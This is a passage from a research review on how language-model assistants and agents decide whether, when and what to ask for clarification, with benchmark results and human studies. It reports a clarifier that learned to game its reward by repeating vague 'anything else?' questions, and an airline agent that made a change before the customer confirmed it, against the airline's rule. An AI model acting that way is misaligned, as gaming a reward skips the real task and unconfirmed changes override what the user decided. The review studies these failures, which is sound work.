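Their method, REVOIR, also compares the value of asking with the value of acting. They tested it against a rule that asks until a confidence score, computed with Xia and colleagues' formula, passes a threshold. The task was to answer ambiguous factual questions from a simulated user. With the small model Llama-3.1-8B, the confidence rule asked an average of 3.9 questions and its answers scored 0.522 out of 1. REVOIR with a low word limit asked about half as many questions, 1.9, and scored slightly higher, at 0.537. With larger models, the two methods gave about equally good answers when the conversation ended with the assistant's reply, and the confidence rule again asked more questions.

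This is close to a test of Xia and colleagues' rule, but it uses only one threshold and an assistant with no objective of its own. Extra questions might help or hurt an agent in a negotiation more than they would this assistant.

In another version of the task, the simulated user could correct a wrong answer, and REVOIR took this into account when deciding whether to ask. It scored 0.57 with as few as 3.6 questions and corrections in total, while the confidence rule needed 12 and scored lower. The confidence rule kept asking until it was sure, although answering and letting the user object would have been quicker.

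Both value-of-information methods look only one question ahead, so they can miss a question that is useful only in combination with a second one. They also don't plan when to ask during a long task. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) notes that such theories predict that the value of a clarification depends on its timing. For example, a coding agent can avoid hours of rework by asking which database to use before it starts rather than at the end.

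### When people ask

Tsvilodub and colleagues ran two experiments to test whether people weigh uncertainty against cost when they decide whether to ask. In the first, 125 people each saw four scenarios and chose replies for characters such as the bartender mentioned earlier, who could list every drink, name only one type or ask what the customer wanted. The bar had two types of drink, with either two or four drinks of each type. Customers were either equally likely to want each type or almost certain to want one of them.

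Uncertainty about the customer's wishes multiplied the odds of asking by about five (95% credible interval 2 to 12) when the list was long, but had no clear effect on asking when it was short. With a short list, uncertainty instead multiplied the odds of listing everything by about seven.

Expected regret explains this pattern well. The bartender can guess and risk being wrong, or list everything and waste some time. Expected regret is the smaller of these two expected losses. If listing everything wastes little time, more uncertainty about the customer doesn't raise the regret, so there is little reason to ask. The researchers fitted a model to people's choices and estimated the penalty for listing everything at 0.32 for the long list and 0.11 for the short one. They put the chance of a wrong guess at 0.49 for an unpredictable customer and 0.17 for a predictable one. Expected regret was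 therefore 0.32 with a long list and an unpredictable customer, 0.17 with a long list and a predictable one, and 0.11 with a short list and either customer.

In the model, the probability of asking rises with regret along an S-shaped curve:

P(ask) = 1 / (1 + e^(−τ × (expected regret − c)))

The parameter c is the regret at which a person is as likely to ask as not, and τ determines how sharply the curve rises. The researchers estimated c at 0.18 and τ at 3.6, which makes the curve fairly flat. By this formula, people ask 62% of the time when regret is 0.32, 44% when it is 0.11, and 34% when it is zero. The curve may describe a group of people well, but an assistant that copied it would ask many pointless questions.

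The model reproduced how often people asked, and it fitted their choices better than versions without cost or without uncertainty. It failed to reproduce some patterns, such as participants' tendency to name whichever type of drink the scenario had mentioned last.

In one scenario of the second experiment, the friend asked for a pot from the kitchen cabinet, and the kitchen had one, two or three closed cabinets. The stakes varied between scenarios, from opening the wrong cabinet to breaking down the wrong door with a sledgehammer. Participants rated from 0 to 100 how likely they were to respond in each of several ways, and the analysis included 118 of the 120 participants.

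| Change in the scenario | Rating for asking | Rating for acting |
|---|---|---|
| From one possibility to two | +19.9 | −25.9 |
| From two possibilities to three | +0.03 | −7.9 |
| From low stakes to high | +4.5 | −6.6 |

Ratings for asking rose once there was any uncertainty but did not rise further as uncertainty increased. Ratings for acting kept falling, though this may be partly because participants had to spread their ratings over more possible actions.

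These results only loosely match what expected regret predicts. Someone who picks a cabinet at random is wrong half the time with two cabinets and two-thirds of the time with three, so the third cabinet raises expected regret by a third. If ratings for asking had risen in proportion, they would have gone up by six or seven points. The 95% credible interval for the actual change was about −5 to +5 points.

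A second problem is that uncertainty increased asking by about the same amount whether the stakes were high or low. Going from one possibility to two raised it by 21 points with high stakes and 19 points with low stakes. The increase should have been much larger with high stakes, because breaking down the wrong door is far worse than opening the wrong cabinet.

Tsvilodub and colleagues suggest that people first decide whether they know enough to act, and that any real doubt is enough to make them consider asking. This is plausible, since asking a friend in the same room takes almost no effort and even a small regret would justify it. But the researchers fitted their model only to the first experiment, so they didn't check whether a single threshold could explain both experiments. They also didn't vary how burdensome it was to ask, for example by making the other person a busy superior. The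 experiments show that people consider both their uncertainty and the consequences of acting wrongly, but not that they calculate regret.

### Answers the model doesn't have

A question has no value if the agent would do the same thing whatever the answer. A seller who can't accept less than the asking price gains little by learning that the buyer wants a discount. In *What Is a Clarification?*, Tang, Tomov and colleagues (2026) apply similar reasoning to a language model's knowledge. Their example is the question "Who voiced the snake in the Jungle Book?", whose answer is Sterling Holloway for the 1967 film and Scarlett Johansson for the 2016 film. One model may have learned both answers, while another has learned only the second.

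Tang and colleagues distinguish *world ambiguity*, which covers all the correct answers a question allows, from *model ambiguity*, which covers only those a particular model can give. On their account, a model should ask for clarification if it can give two or more valid answers, answer if it can give only one, and abstain if it can give none.

A model can't easily tell which of its answers are valid, so researchers developed a check called CircleClar. The model first lists all the answers it finds plausible, repeating this several times. For each answer, it writes a more specific question that should have only that answer, such as "Who voiced the snake in the 1967 film?" It then answers the specific question repeatedly. If it reliably gives the original answer, that answer counts as one the model can give.

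CircleClar identified these answers better than the alternatives in seven of twelve combinations of model and dataset. It was also the best overall at detecting model ambiguity. Most of the older methods in the comparison, a group that included INTENT-SIM, did little better than chance at this. The researchers note that such methods do well at detecting world ambiguity.

The three-way rule is less convincing for a model that has only one answer. If it has information only about the 2016 film, it will reply "Scarlett Johansson" to a user who meant the 1967 one. A question could have helped even though the model had no second answer, because the user would have been better off with "I don't know about that version". Naming the film in the reply would avoid most of the harm without a question. A model that can search the web could also look up the missing answer once the user said which film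 they meant.

The rule also ignores how likely each reading is, as Tang and colleagues acknowledge. A model that has information about both films would ask even if 99% of users meant the newer one. Expected regret would be very low in that case, so the model should answer without asking.

### Recognizing ambiguity without asking

A model can identify a request as ambiguous and still not ask about it. Su and Cardie (2026), in *Knowing but Not Showing*, tested ten models on 1,000 factual questions, 575 of them ambiguous. "Who played Annie?", for example, has different answers for the 1982, 1999 and 2014 films. In one test, the models judged whether each question was ambiguous. In another, they responded to it, and a separate model checked whether the reply contained a clarifying question.

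The table shows the results for five of the ten. The last column is for ambiguous questions only.

| Model | Ambiguous questions it called ambiguous | Clear questions it called ambiguous | Replies with a clarifying question |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 75.5% | 51.8% | 0.3% |
| GPT-4o | 80.3% | 61.9% | 0.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 54.8% | 30.4% | 2.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 68.7% | 61.6% | 4.9% |
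| Qwen2.5-14B | 69.7% | 68.2% | 1.9% |

Nine of the ten models recognized more than half of the ambiguous questions, but none asked for clarification on more than 4.9% of them. Su and Cardie conclude that the models detect the ambiguity without showing it, and suspect that training rewards confident, helpful-looking answers more than admissions of doubt.

The models may have been worse at recognizing ambiguity than this suggests, because they also called many clear questions ambiguous. Qwen2.5-14B applied that label almost as often to clear questions as to ambiguous ones. With the two kinds of question weighted equally, the ten models classified between 51% and 62% correctly, compared with 50% for guessing. A model that asked whenever it judged a question ambiguous would therefore have asked far too often. The few clarifying questions the models did ask were poorly targeted too. Claude 3.5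 Haiku asked for clarification on 5.4% of the clear questions, a slightly higher rate than on the ambiguous ones.

The second test's prompt told the models to answer, which may also have discouraged them from asking clarifying questions. The result is still relevant, because users who type a question usually expect an answer too.

Giving the models relevant passages from Wikipedia reduced asking further. The highest rate of asking about ambiguous questions fell from 4.9% to 2.4%, and four models stopped asking about them entirely. The passages raised average accuracy from 46% to 55% on ambiguous questions and from 54% to 67% on clear ones, but they also made several models more likely to call any question clear. GPT-4o recognized 62% of ambiguous questions, down from 80%, and 64% of clear ones, up from 38%. If a passage about the 1982 film provides a convincing answer to "Who played Annie?",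 a model may miss that the user could have meant another version. An assistant that searches the web before replying could make the same mistake.

These models are old, but more reasoning doesn't seem to solve the problem by itself. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues gave GPT-5.4-mini the option to ask questions and varied how much it reasoned before replying. It rarely asked at any effort setting above "low", and other reasoning models showed a similar trend. The researchers suggest that the models use the extra reasoning to improve their answers rather than to consider whether they need more information.

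### How often deployed agents ask

Mistakes matter more when a model acts on someone's behalf, as coding agents do when they edit files and run commands. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analyzes about 500,000 sessions with Claude Code, the company's coding agent. Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest ones. Overall, it asked more often than users interrupted it, and its questions increased faster than their interruptions as tasks became more complex.

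Anthropic had Claude classify why it stopped working and returned to the user. The most common reasons were:

| Reason for stopping | Share |
|---|---|
| To offer a choice between approaches | 35% |
| To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% |
| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% |
| To request missing credentials or access | 12% |
| To get approval before acting | 11% |

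The first and third reasons concern what the user wants, and together they account for about half of the stops. Most of the other stops concern facts, access or permission. Many of these are necessary, and a better estimate of the user's goal would not prevent them.

A sensible agent would ask more questions on harder tasks, because there is more to misunderstand and more work to lose. Anthropic takes this pattern as a sign that Claude has some awareness of its own uncertainty. But it cautions that Claude may stop at the wrong moments or ask unnecessary questions, and that product features such as Plan Mode may affect the results. Anthropic also trains Claude to ask when a task is ambiguous, so other companies' agents may behave differently.

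*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) reports that coding agents "rarely stop to ask users for clarification". The study covers almost 18,000 sessions from programmers who agreed to share their logs, and about 69% of the data comes from Claude Code. Users interrupted the agent in 4.5% of turns and pushed back in 45.7%, by correcting it, rejecting its work or reporting a failure.

The two reports are compatible. Anthropic found that users interrupted Claude Code in only about 5% to 9% of turns, depending on their experience, so an agent can ask more often than users interrupt and still ask rarely. Not all the pushback shows that the agent should have asked. Some users may have been reporting bugs in code that had the right goal, which a question about the goal would not have prevented. Some corrections may also have been quicker than answering a question in advance, as in the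 version of REVOIR's task where users could object. But a correction can mean discarding code. Only 59% of the code that agents wrote ended up in what users saved to their projects, and misunderstandings probably account for some of the waste.

Tests with simulated users suggest that recent agents also ask about the wrong things. In *PersonaCUABench*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2026) gave nine models 74 web-browser tasks, such as finding information, sending an email or booking a stay. Each model received the original instructions and four versions reworded by different simulated users, who might leave out requirements or add their own. The models could ask up to five questions per task. They completed an average of 69% of the requirements with the original instructions and 44% with a user's version.

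The agents asked 609 questions, but only 24% were about a requirement the user had left out. In 60% of the cases where an agent lost points, it had tried to do what the user asked and got something wrong, so missing information was not the only difficulty. Li and colleagues also required GPT-6 Astra to ask a clarifying question, but this did not make up for the lost performance.

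## Choosing the question and training a model to choose it

Once an agent has decided to ask, it must choose a good question. Researchers mainly score candidate questions by how much the answer should reduce the agent's uncertainty, or by how much it should improve what the agent does next. Some use these scores to pick a question during the conversation, while others use them as rewards to train a model that picks one by itself.

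### Information gain and value of information

*Information gain* is the average reduction in entropy that an agent can expect from the answer to a question:

Information gain = H(goal) − Σ P(a) × H(goal | a)

H(goal) is the entropy of the belief before asking. The sum runs over the possible answers a, and H(goal | a) is the entropy that remains after answer a. With natural logarithms, the unit is the *nat*.

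When the bicycle buyer asked to come by tonight, the seller assigned a probability of 30% to goal A (a low price), 64% to goal B (pickup tonight) and 6% to goal C (assurance about condition), with an entropy of 0.82 nats. Suppose the seller asks, "Are you mainly looking for a low price?" and only a buyer with goal A says yes. A yes reduces the entropy to 0. A no, which has a 70% chance, leaves B at 91% and C at 9%, with an entropy of 0.30 nats. The average entropy after the question is 0.21 nats, so the information gain is 0.61 nats.

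*CLARINET* (2024), a method for asking questions to find the item a user is searching for, uses an equivalent formula. It takes the entropy of the answer and subtracts the entropy the answer would still have if the agent knew the goal. When the goal fully determines the answer, the second term is zero and the gain is the entropy of the answer. The best yes-or-no question then splits the probability in half, as in 20 Questions. The second term rules out questions whose answers vary for reasons unrelated to the goal. For example, the seller can't predict the buyer's favorite color, but learning it wouldn't help the seller tell a bargain hunter from someone in a hurry.

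The value of information, by contrast, depends on what the agent can do with the answer:

Value = Σ P(a) × (best expected outcome after a) − (best expected outcome now)

The two measures can rank questions differently when some mistakes are worse than others. Suppose a reply that suits the buyer's goal earns the seller 1 and other replies usually earn 0. But if the buyer cares about the bicycle's condition and the seller doesn't describe it, the buyer will later find a fault and demand compensation, which costs the seller 10. If the seller doesn't ask a question, the expected outcome is 0.64 − 0.61 = 0.03 for offering pickup tonight, −0.30 for offering a discount, and 0.06 for describing the condition. Describing the condition is therefore the best choice, even though there is only a 6% chance that the buyer wants it.

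| Question | Information gain | Expected outcome with the answer | Value of information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is it A? | 0.61 | 0.36 | 0.30 |
| Is it B? | 0.66 | 0.70 | 0.64 |
| Is it C? | 0.23 | 0.70 | 0.64 |

The buyer will almost certainly answer no to "Is it C?", so the seller expects to learn little from asking. But a no makes it safe to offer pickup tonight, which is worth a lot. After a no to "Is it A?", goal C still has a 9% chance, so the seller still has to describe the condition to avoid the loss of 10. A seller choosing between the two by information gain would ask "Is it A?", even though it is worth less than half as much as "Is it C?".

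"Is it B?" has the highest information gain and ties for the highest value, so choosing by information gain would have worked well here if the seller had thought of that question. When every wrong guess earned 0, the question about condition had a value of only 0.06. Raising the stakes multiplied that value by more than ten, while the question's information gain stayed at 0.23.

Information gain is easier to use because nobody has to say how good each outcome is. Yang and colleagues use it to select questions for CLAIM's training data. They simulate an answer to each candidate question, have their five models respond to the query again, and keep the question that most reduces disagreement among the models' responses. *Learning to Ask Good Questions* (2018) had already ranked clarifying questions by value for forum posts, weighting the usefulness of each possible answer by its probability.

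### Calculating the value during a conversation

Nguyen-Hien and colleagues compared the two measures by building a version of REVOIR that scores questions by information gain. They ran it on ambiguous factual questions with GPT-5.4-mini, in the setting where the conversation ends with the assistant's answer. The answers were about as good as REVOIR's, but the information-gain version and the rule based on a confidence threshold asked 1.3 to 2.8 times as many questions.

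Both versions of REVOIR subtract a penalty for long messages. Subtracting it from value is straightforward because value is on the same scale as the outcome. Information gain is measured in nats, which share no scale with a user's time, so a developer who uses it also has to decide how many nats justify a question.

In a second test, the assistant cooked in a simulated kitchen with more than 230 objects while respecting preferences that the user had not mentioned, such as non-dairy milk. When its prompt included other users' preferences as examples, REVOIR satisfied 56% to 59% of the preferences. A model that earlier researchers had trained for this task satisfied 44% and asked about five times as many questions. Without the examples, REVOIR satisfied about half of the preferences, roughly the same as an assistant that always asked, but it asked only one-eleventh as many questions. REVOIR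 had to ask all its questions before it started cooking, while the others could ask along the way.

A model can thus ask good questions without being trained to, but REVOIR needs a lot of computation for each message. In the factual task, it tests five candidate questions against five possible goals every time. Dong and colleagues keep their version of the calculation manageable by allowing only yes-or-no and multiple-choice questions, which excludes open questions such as "What is it for?" A trained model can write any question without first simulating the answers.

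### Rewarding questions that reveal the goal

Chatbot developers usually train models on people's preferences between single replies, which makes it hard to reward a question for the better answer it leads to. *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions* (2024) simulated the next turns of the conversation and favored questions that led to good answers for users who meant different things by the same request. This worked better than training on preferences between single replies.

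In *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain*, Deng, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a model to ask questions during longer tasks. They used *τ-bench* (2024), a set of test tasks in which an agent serves shop or airline customers played by a language model. The agent can look up and change orders or bookings with software tools, and it has to follow the company's rules. *On Generalization in Agentic Tool Calling* (2025) reports criticisms that τ-bench covers few kinds of work and that simulated customers may be less unpredictable than real ones. *MUA-RL* (2025) describes a newer version that adds 114 telecom tasks in which the customer can also use tools.

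In Deng and colleagues' setup, the customer starts with a vague instruction and the agent never sees the full goal. After each tool call, a separate model called the *clarifier* reads the conversation and either asks the customer one question or stays silent. The reward for a question is

R = [log P(G | x, Q, A) − log P(G | x)] / L

G is the text of the customer's real goal, L is its length in tokens, x is the conversation so far, Q is the question and A is the customer's answer. A program computes the two probabilities by feeding the goal to the clarifier token by token and recording the probability the clarifier assigns to each one. The reward is positive if the exchange made the real goal easier to predict. If the clarifier doesn't ask a question, the prediction doesn't change and the reward is zero.

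In one example, a customer wants to exchange black sneakers in size 6 for gray leather ones in size 10 and pay with a gift card. Before the clarifier asks anything, the average log-probability of the goal is −3.26 per token. If it asks whether the customer still wants the gray sneakers, the customer says yes, and the average falls slightly to −3.32, for a reward of −0.05. If it asks how the customer wants to pay, the customer gives the gift card's number, and the average rises to −2.62, for a reward of 0.65. Each token of the goal is then almost twice as probable, on average, as it was before the question.

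If the model's probabilities are accurate, this reward matches the information gain per token when averaged over many goals and answers. In a single conversation the two can differ. If an answer makes the model more certain of a wrong goal, the model's entropy falls but the reward is negative. Training can therefore discourage confident mistakes that an entropy threshold can't detect.

The reward still doesn't account for how much each mistake would matter. It also depends on how a detail is written. Recovering a gift card's number raises the reward a great deal because the number is long and impossible to guess, while recovering a single word that decides which product arrives might raise it much less.

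Training also depended on how the simulated customer behaved. In early experiments, the customer cooperatively revealed the next part of its goal when asked vague questions like "Is there any additional information you would like to provide?", and the clarifier soon learned to ask them over and over. Deng and colleagues therefore trained it with a stricter customer, which answered vague questions with "No, that's all" or "Just do what I asked" and gave details only in reply to specific ones. They tested it with the original, more cooperative customer.

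### Results on τ-bench

The clarifier was Qwen3-1.7B, a very small model, and it assisted a larger agent, Qwen3-8B. Deng and colleagues trained the clarifier on 500 shop conversations with reinforcement learning. For each situation, the clarifier proposed several questions, and training made those with above-average rewards more likely. The researchers then tested it on 115 new shop tasks and 50 airline tasks. The table shows the percentage of tasks the agent completed. The average weights the shop and the airline equally.

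| Clarifier | Shop | Airline | Average | Questions per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.5 | 14.3 | 15.4 | 0 |
| Untrained | 16.5 | 13.3 | 14.9 | 4.2 |
| Trained on a judge's scores | 18.3 | 8.0 | 13.2 | 2.9 |
| Trained on the goal's probability after the answer | 15.6 | 10.0 | 12.8 | 2.4 |
| Trained on information gain | 18.3 | 17.3 | 17.8 | 1.3 |

The judge was a language model that scored questions for quality and relevance. Training on its scores worked as well as training on information gain in the shop, where the training conversations took place. It did badly for the airline, which suggests that questions that score well don't always help.

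These differences come from few tasks. The gain from 15.4% to 17.8% amounts to about two more shop tasks and one or two more airline tasks. The reward in the fourth row leaves out the goal's probability before the question. This shouldn't change which questions training favors, except perhaps through the way the program scores silence, because training compares questions for the same situation and they all share that starting probability. The five-point gap between two such similar rewards therefore suggests that results vary a lot from one training run to the next.

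Results with other models are more reassuring. Deng and colleagues paired the same trained clarifier with five agents and compared it with an untrained clarifier, Qwen3-8B.

| Agent | No clarifier | Untrained Qwen3-8B | Trained Qwen3-1.7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 15.4 | 11.9 | 17.8 |
| Qwen3-32B | 18.7 | 15.9 | 21.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 35.7 | 34.0 | 40.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 33.3 | 39.6 | 39.7 |
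| GLM-4-32B | 15.0 | 13.5 | 16.5 |
| Average | 23.6 | 23.0 | 27.3 |

All five agents did better with the trained clarifier, by 3.7 points on average. It asked 1.2 questions per task, but conversations grew by only 0.3 steps because the agents often needed fewer steps elsewhere. Two other small models also became better clarifiers after the same training. The direction of the effect seems fairly reliable, although every comparison used the same 165 tasks. With DeepSeek-V3.2, the untrained clarifier helped just as much, but it asked 2.7 questions per task, compared with 0.7 for the trained one.

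The agents still failed most tasks, and vague instructions were only part of the reason. Qwen3-8B completed 18% of tasks even when the customer gave it every detail in the first message.

The clarifier can also ask too late, because it acts only after a tool call. In one case, an airline customer asked for a cabin upgrade for "up to $600", which could have meant the upgrade alone or the total price. The agent bought the upgrade before the clarifier asked which the customer meant. The price was acceptable, but the agent had broken the airline's rule that customers must confirm a change first. When actions are hard to reverse, the clarifier would have to read the agent's plan before it is carried out.

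### Hiding details and rewarding their recovery

Pranav M R and colleagues reward the final result of a conversation rather than each question. They trained Qwen3-8B to ask users about images they want, in four steps:

1. A language model splits a detailed description of a photograph into at least 20 separate details.
2. A program hides between 1 and 15 of them, and another model turns the rest into an ordinary request.
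3. The assistant questions a simulated user who can see the full description but should answer only what the assistant asks.
4. The assistant writes a final description, and a judge checks which hidden details it contains. The reward is the share recovered.

In one case, the request describes a yellow, diamond-shaped caution sign on a pole. It doesn't mention that the sign shows a black horse and buggy, that they face right or that the sky is blue.

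This reward is closely related to the value of information. When we add up the values of all the questions in a conversation, the intermediate terms cancel, leaving the final outcome minus the outcome without any questions. Rewarding the final description therefore rewards the questions' combined value. It can also credit a question that is useful only because of a later one, which methods that look only one question ahead miss.

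But the reward counts every hidden detail equally. In the example of the family breakfast for a furniture catalog, recovering the food would earn as much as recovering the table. The program does use a language model's importance ratings to hide important details more often, so questions about them are rewarded more often. Weighting the final scores by importance made almost no difference. The ratings also reflect how much a detail matters to the picture in general, not to a particular user's purpose.

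Pranav M R and colleagues tested the assistant on 78 new descriptions, allowing it as many questions as there were hidden details. It recovered 27.7% of the details before training and 78.2% after. When it could not ask questions, it recovered 14.8% before training and 13.6% after, so training improved its questions rather than its guesses.

The simulated user in this experiment might also have revealed too much. The researchers checked this by having a judge examine 667 of its answers to the trained assistant. The assistant hadn't asked about only 1% of the hidden details in these answers. It had asked for 18% specifically and for 81% by topic, as in "What should be included in the background?" Questions by topic are broad, and 31% of the answers revealed two or more hidden details. They are still more focused than the "anything else?" questions that Deng and colleagues' clarifier learned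 to ask, because the assistant has to identify which part of the picture to ask about.

The assistant did worse when it could decide for itself when to stop. It could now ask up to twice as many questions as there were hidden details, but with a patient user it asked about 1.9 fewer than before. A second version, trained with impatient users who might quit at any time, asked about 4.8 fewer. The share of hidden details recovered fell by 7 to 13 percentage points across both versions and both kinds of user, probably because training had always fixed the number of questions, so the assistant never practiced stopping. The version trained with impatient users also recovered fewer details from impatient users (65.9%) than the version trained with patient users did (69.1%).

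### A test with people

To see whether this training helps real users, Pranav M R and colleagues ran a preregistered study, with the plan published in advance. Each of the 76 participants played six rounds, three with the trained assistant and three with the untrained one. In each round, they saw a photograph, wrote a request for an image like it and answered the assistant's questions. The assistant kept asking until the participant chose to stop, up to a limit of 15 questions. An image model then drew a single picture from the assistant's final description. The researchers promised a bonus for close matches.

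| Average per round | Untrained | Trained |
|---|---|---|
| Questions answered | 4.90 | 2.81 |
| Time | 534 seconds | 440 seconds |
| Words in questions and answers | 195 | 267 |
| Gain in image similarity | 0.0085 | 0.0160 |
| Tokens the assistant generated | 5,563 | 2,698 |

The gain in image similarity measures how much closer the final picture came to the photograph than a picture drawn from the participant's first request. This gain was almost twice as large with the trained assistant, although participants answered fewer questions and finished sooner. The trained assistant's advantage was clearest when participants answered three to five questions and was not significant when they answered none or one, which suggests that the advantage came from the conversation.

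The trained assistant's questions were about 21 words longer than the untrained assistant's, and participants gave it longer answers with less hedging, so they read and wrote more in total. The trained assistant asked fewer yes-or-no questions and more questions about what to include in a part of the scene, whereas the untrained assistant might ask, "What color are the lanterns?"

Participants decided when to stop, so the lower number of questions doesn't show that the assistant had learned when to stop. Pranav M R and colleagues suspect that people stopped once they felt they had communicated enough. Longer questions could also have tired them sooner. The study measured neither satisfaction nor mental effort, so it can't distinguish between these explanations.

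Similarity is also an indirect measure of success. A program converted both pictures to lists of numbers and compared them, and a gain of 0.016 on a scale with a maximum of 1 may be hard to see. The task was unusually well suited to questions because participants could look at the photograph the whole time. Someone ordering a picture for a catalog may not know what it should look like until they see a draft. The study compared one small model with its untrained version, so it doesn't show whether the trained assistant would beat a stronger model with a good prompt or a method such as REVOIR.

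Still, this is better evidence than simulation alone, because the assistant was trained only with simulated users and the benefit carried over to people who wrote their own requests and could quit at any time.

### Vague, contradictory and mistaken replies

Real users don't always answer the question. *ClarifyMT-Bench* (Luo, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tests how models respond when users don't. It has 1,020 ambiguous requests, each followed by a clarifying question and six types of reply. The model must then decide whether to ask again or answer. In one example, the user wants a plan for a three-day trip, and the assistant has asked about the destination, dates and budget. The table shows how often ten models made the right decision.

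| Type of reply | Example | Right decision | Average accuracy | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Precise | Names a city, dates and a budget | Answer | 66% | 37–97% |
| Vague | "Somewhere in Japan in early spring." | Ask | 77% | 37–96% |
| Off topic | "Is Japan safe to travel right now?" | Ask | 84% | 60–96% |
| Contradictory | Wants a cheap trip, then a fancy one | Ask | 79% | 42–97% |
| Factually wrong | Wants to see the Eiffel Tower in Kyoto | Ask | 73% | 39–94% |
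| Refusal | "Just make the plan for me. Anything is fine." | Answer | 44% | 15–73% |

These results point to too much asking, whereas Luo and colleagues conclude that models tend to answer too early, especially as conversations get longer. The models asked again in 45% of the cases where they should have answered, and answered in 22% of the cases where they should have asked. Gemini 2.5 Flash respected a refusal only 15% of the time, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 kept asking in 63% of cases after a user had given precise details. The small model Qwen2.5-7B, by contrast, answered almost regardless of the reply.

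The main evidence that models answer too early is that their accuracy falls over successive turns. GPT-4.1, for instance, fell from 78% at the first decision to 57% at the second. But the table above also appears to cover the second decision, and GPT-4.1 scored 72% there. For all ten models, the lower second-decision figure is within one percentage point of the first-decision accuracy multiplied by the accuracy in the table. The lower figure was therefore probably calculated by counting a conversation as correct only if both decisions were right, in which case much of the decline comes from the scoring.

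The models also had to begin every reply with "The answer is" or "The clarifying question is". This ruled out proposing a plan for Kyoto in late March and inviting changes, a sensible approach to many vague replies. A reader might also take the contradictory reply as a change of mind and plan the fancy trip.

To improve these decisions, Luo and colleagues built ClarifyAgent, which splits the work into several prompts. One has the model record which details the user has given and whether any conflict. Another has it guess which of the six types of user it is dealing with, and a third has it decide whether to ask. This raised average accuracy from 71% to 88% with Llama-3.1-8B and from 58% to 88% with Qwen2.5-7B. INTENT-SIM, which simulates possible replies to estimate ambiguity, reached only about 60% with either model. But the comparison favors ClarifyAgent, because the benchmark uses the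 same six types to determine the right decision, so recognizing the type is enough to get the answer. Real users are harder to classify, and one person may be precise about dates and vague about money.

Agents can also handle unreliable replies by adjusting their probabilities. Suppose the bicycle seller asks, "Are you worried about its condition?" and expects one buyer in ten to give the wrong answer, perhaps from misreading it. If the loss from missing goal C is still 10, the value of the question falls from 0.64 to 0.51, and its information gain falls from 0.23 to 0.09 nats. The question is still well worth asking. After a yes, the chance of goal C is only 37%, but the seller should describe the condition anyway because the possible loss is large.

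### When to stop

Luo and colleagues define the ideal stopping point as the point where the user has supplied every required detail and none of them conflict. This works for booking a flight, where a form could list what the agent needs. For open-ended requests, it's often unclear which details are required. The researchers found these details too expensive and ambiguous to label, so they derived the right decisions from the type of reply.

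*A knowledge-guided agentic framework for mitigating patient-context ambiguity in health queries* (2026) uses rules that a program can check. Its system asks patients about symptoms and stops when one diagnosis has a probability above 95%, when no remaining question has any information gain, or after five questions. If the answers rule out every diagnosis on its list, the system records the case as unresolved rather than having a language model invent a new diagnosis. But each answer eliminates all the diagnoses that don't fit it, so a patient who misunderstands one question can permanently rule out the right diagnosis. If answers only lowered the probability of these diagnoses, later answers could correct the mistake.

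The 95% threshold also doesn't account for how serious the remaining 5% might be. And a question with some information gain may still not be worth the patient's time. The value-of-information rule avoids both problems if its estimates are right.

A fixed limit on the number of questions is cruder but protects against badly estimated values. Deng and colleagues varied how many questions their clarifier could ask and found that success rose from about 15% with no questions to more than 21% with a moderate limit. Raising the limit above 16 made conversations longer without further gain. They suggest that the extra exchanges distracted the agent from the details it needed.

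Asking more often doesn't reliably lead to success in longer office tasks either. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* let models ask questions at any point. In sessions where GPT-5.2 asked anything, it asked 1.7 questions on average, while Claude always asked exactly one. GPT-5.2 succeeded in 3% of its sessions and Claude in 11%. GPT-5.2's questions were more specific, such as which quarter's data to use, while Claude asked about general matters such as the output format. The models differ in many other ways, so their questions may have had little to do with the result.

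The right time to stop also depends on who is answering. *Don't Guess, Just Ask* (2026) had models clarify software requirements with several kinds of simulated user. An expert who cared about details provided most of the information in the first few rounds, and the models soon stopped asking. A vague user provided little in any round, yet the models tended to ask for longer, apparently because information was still missing, even though this user was unlikely to supply it.

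An agent could avoid this by learning from each reply how useful the next one is likely to be. After two vague answers, it should expect a third and consider showing the user a draft instead of asking again. REVOIR's calculation would need a realistic model of the user to do this, because it simulates answers from someone with a definite goal. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues report that REVOIR also worked with an inattentive simulated user, but they have not yet tested it with people.

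## Phrasing the question through the prompt

After an agent chooses what to ask about, it still has to word the question. "Why are you in such a hurry?" and "Do you need it for tomorrow?" could both reveal that the bicycle buyer cares about getting it tonight, but the first sounds like an accusation. Xia and colleagues tried to avoid this problem by instructing the agent in its prompt that, when its confidence is low, it should ask questions that feel "conversational rather than interrogative".

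The paper describes this instruction in one sentence, and the prompt isn't published. It's also unclear which model receives the instruction. The description concerns the prompts for GPT-4o, which estimates the partner's goal, but the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B writes the replies. If Qwen receives only the list of goals and probabilities, the instruction may never reach the model that words the question.

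Their results can't show whether the wording matters either. They tested Qwen alone, with the full method, and with the partner's real goal in its prompt, but never with the full method minus this instruction. Any benefit from tactful wording can't be separated from the benefit of tracking the partner's goal. Most of the evidence on wording comes from research on people and on search engines.

### Why a question can offend

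The best-known theory of politeness comes from Penelope Brown and Stephen Levinson's *Politeness* (1987). They argue that everyone has two social wants, which they call *face*. Negative face is the wish to act freely and be left alone, and positive face is the wish for others' approval. A question can threaten negative face by pressing the partner to respond, and perhaps to reveal something private, and it can threaten positive face by implying criticism. Someone who asks a buyer "Can you afford it?" is requesting financial information and suggesting that the answer might be no.

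Brown and Levinson estimate how serious such a threat is by adding three factors:

W = D + P + R

W is the weight of the threat, D is the social distance between the speaker and the listener, P is the listener's power over the speaker, and R is how much of an imposition the culture considers the act. Nobody measures these in fixed units, but the formula makes useful predictions. For example, a question about money is more threatening between strangers than between friends, while a question about pickup times poses little threat in either case.

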